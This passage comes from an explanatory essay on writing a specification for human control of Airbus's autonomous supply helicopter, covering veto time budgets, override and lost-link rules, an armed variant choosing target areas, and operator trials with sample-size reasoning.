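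Engineers using the framework first identify all these parts. They then examine control close to the machine, control from further away, the chain of people required for tracing, and the human reasons required for tracking. They ask what each person or organisation can change, and whether that person or organisation knows enough to change it.

Whoever publishes airspace closures has some control over the helicopter's route. So does anyone else who can send a notice that the software accepts, and a forged closure could divert the aircraft towards an enemy. The specification must therefore include a way to authenticate notices. An analysis limited to the operator's console could easily miss this requirement.

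Calvert also includes changes over time. Designers can update the software, and operators can gain skill or receive more training, any of which can alter the time budget. If an update makes the screen take two seconds longer to display a route, the operator loses two seconds even though the flight software is unchanged.

Calvert derived the framework's nine principles from research on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, and consulted six experts about which related concepts to include. He did not test the framework on a working system, and he leaves the details of shared control to each application. The framework is therefore more useful for identifying people whom a specification leaves out than for measuring how much control each person has.

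### Eight requirements and how to fail them

The methods lead to a specification like this:

| Subject | Requirement | The design fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Deliver the cargo to the assigned site and stay out of closed airspace; change the route but never the destination | A closure over the destination makes the helicopter choose another site by itself |
| Operational domain | Re-route only at speeds up to 135 knots, with a current map, an authentic closure notice and 20 minutes of fuel left at landing; otherwise hold and alert the operator | In simulation, the software accepts a forged notice or plans to use the reserve |
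| Authority | One console commands at a time; the old team keeps command until the new team confirms | An interrupted handover leaves both consoles in command, or neither |
| Displays | Show the new route, the reason for it, the time left to refuse and what will happen without a reply | The screen goes blank in a trial and more than one operator in 20 cannot say what the helicopter will do next |
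| Override | A hold command takes effect within 2 seconds and never sends the helicopter back to a closed route | A hold ordered at the last permitted moment, in the strongest permitted wind, ends in a forbidden area |
| Lost link | Follow the last accepted route for up to 10 minutes, then land at a site chosen before take-off | Controllers who have the plan cannot predict where the helicopter will go |
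| Logging | Record notices, routes, screens, commands, the console in charge and the software version | An investigator with only the log cannot tell who was in command or what they could see |
| Responsibility | Name who approved each limit; blame an operator for a missed veto only if there was enough time to use it | The named person cannot explain the limit, or a mock inquiry blames an operator who had 12 seconds for a 13-second task |

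The lost-link requirement has a time limit because the failure that cuts the link may also stop closure notices from arriving. In ten minutes, the helicopter flies 22.5 nautical miles and could enter an area that closed after the link failed. A separate receiver for closure notices would reduce this risk. Without one, the planner has to choose a shorter limit wherever closures are common.

The purpose requirement also restricts how the helicopter chooses a landing spot. In the spring tests, the helicopter could look for another spot if it found obstacles. Moving 50 metres within the assigned site is sensible, but moving to the next village could deliver the cargo to the wrong people. The specification should therefore define the site's boundary.

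### Choosing a target area

Defense One's *Airbus’ autonomous supply-helicopter effort may pave the way for an armed model* (2026) reports that company officials see a possible role for the MQ-72C carrying "launched effects", which are small drones and other devices that an aircraft releases in flight. If an armed version used the re-routing software to choose an area for its munitions to search for targets, much of the specification would no longer work, even though the software would still be comparing places on a map.

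| Subject | On the armed helicopter |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fails: the software may propose an area, but a commander must choose it |
| Operational domain | Needs rewriting to cover decoys, jamming and civilians who move |
| Authority | The handover rule survives, but releasing a weapon needs separate permission |
| Displays | Survive in form, but must also show who may be in the area and how old the information is |
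| Override | Survives only in part, because holding the helicopter does not stop a munition it has released |
| Lost link | The flight plan survives, but the weapons lock |
| Logging | Survives, with the intelligence behind the choice added |
| Responsibility | Survives, with the commander named for the area and duration |

The purpose requirement fails because software that chooses the area also chooses one of the limits meant to constrain it. Van Diggelen and colleagues would also reject letting software choose the area, because they hold that machines may carry out moral decisions but not make them.

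The time budget survives as a method, but with very different numbers. If an operator needs 20 seconds to examine each of 30 buildings in the proposed area and another minute to decide, the total is:

2 + 600 + 60 + 1 + 2 = 665 seconds

The helicopter flies about 25 nautical miles in that time. A 12-second veto would be almost useless, so the commander has to approve the area much earlier, and without that approval the system must release nothing. Releasing nothing can also lead to deaths if troops are waiting for support, but the commander can weigh this before the mission.

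### Trials with operators

Requirements that depend on how people act need to be tested with people. Neogi and colleagues note that American rules for large aircraft already require equipment to "enable the flightcrew to intervene in a manner appropriate to the task", but they found no established industry document on how to validate assumptions about crews' responses. After the 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two standards committees to address the problem, and a joint subcommittee has begun drafting reports.

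A trial for the helicopter should use the people who will do the job, with the training they will receive. Sanchez (2026) reports in *SAS 2026* that, according to Airbus, operators need only minimal training. Patriot's history is a good reason to test that claim.

The operators would supervise simulated flights for several hours. Most proposed routes would be sound, but occasionally one would cross a field where another helicopter is landing or use too much fuel. Researchers would record how long each operator takes at every stage of the time budget, how many bad routes they stop, and how many good ones they refuse. They would also run the same flights without a veto. If the veto does not improve the results, it adds no control.

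Surprise is important, because an operator who has seen one bad route will look for the next. To show with about 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of operators miss their first bad route, researchers would need about:

3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 operators without a single miss

Sixty trials with the same five operators would not provide equivalent evidence. A smaller study can still reveal an unworkable display, but it cannot support the 5 per cent claim.

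Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest three measures of human control: whether people feel in control; whether they have the expertise, time and awareness to decide; and whether they later judge the team's decisions ethically appropriate. Questionnaires are useful for the first and third but cannot replace the second, because an operator who lacks the expertise, time or awareness to decide may still feel in control when every proposal happens to be good.

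The trials should also include failures that have no checklist. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55 per cent of the incidents, and no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction in more than 45 per cent of those cases. An operator therefore needs general controls, such as hold, land and take over, as well as a button for each expected problem.

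### When a specification becomes paperwork

A company might complete every row of the specification without giving anyone more control. Boeing completed a safety assessment of the 737 MAX's stabiliser function, but it did not prevent the accidents. A long document can make matters worse if managers treat its length as evidence of safety.

Van Diggelen and colleagues share some of this concern and write that a simple checklist cannot capture the design of meaningful human control. Calvert likewise describes his framework as guidance that nobody should follow blindly. None of the methods comes with strong evidence that using it prevents accidents.

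The objection is much weaker when a failed test has consequences. If operators need 13 seconds and have 12, someone independent of the project's schedule must be able to stop the helicopter from entering service until the design changes. Any later change to its speed, screen, link or training should require a new measurement. The documents can then be short because the trials provide the evidence.

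A team under pressure could choose easy scenarios or set the pass mark after seeing the results. Giving an independent reviewer the scenarios and limits before the trial makes this harder. The reviewer can also ask which requirement last forced a change to the helicopter. If none ever has, the tests are probably too easy.
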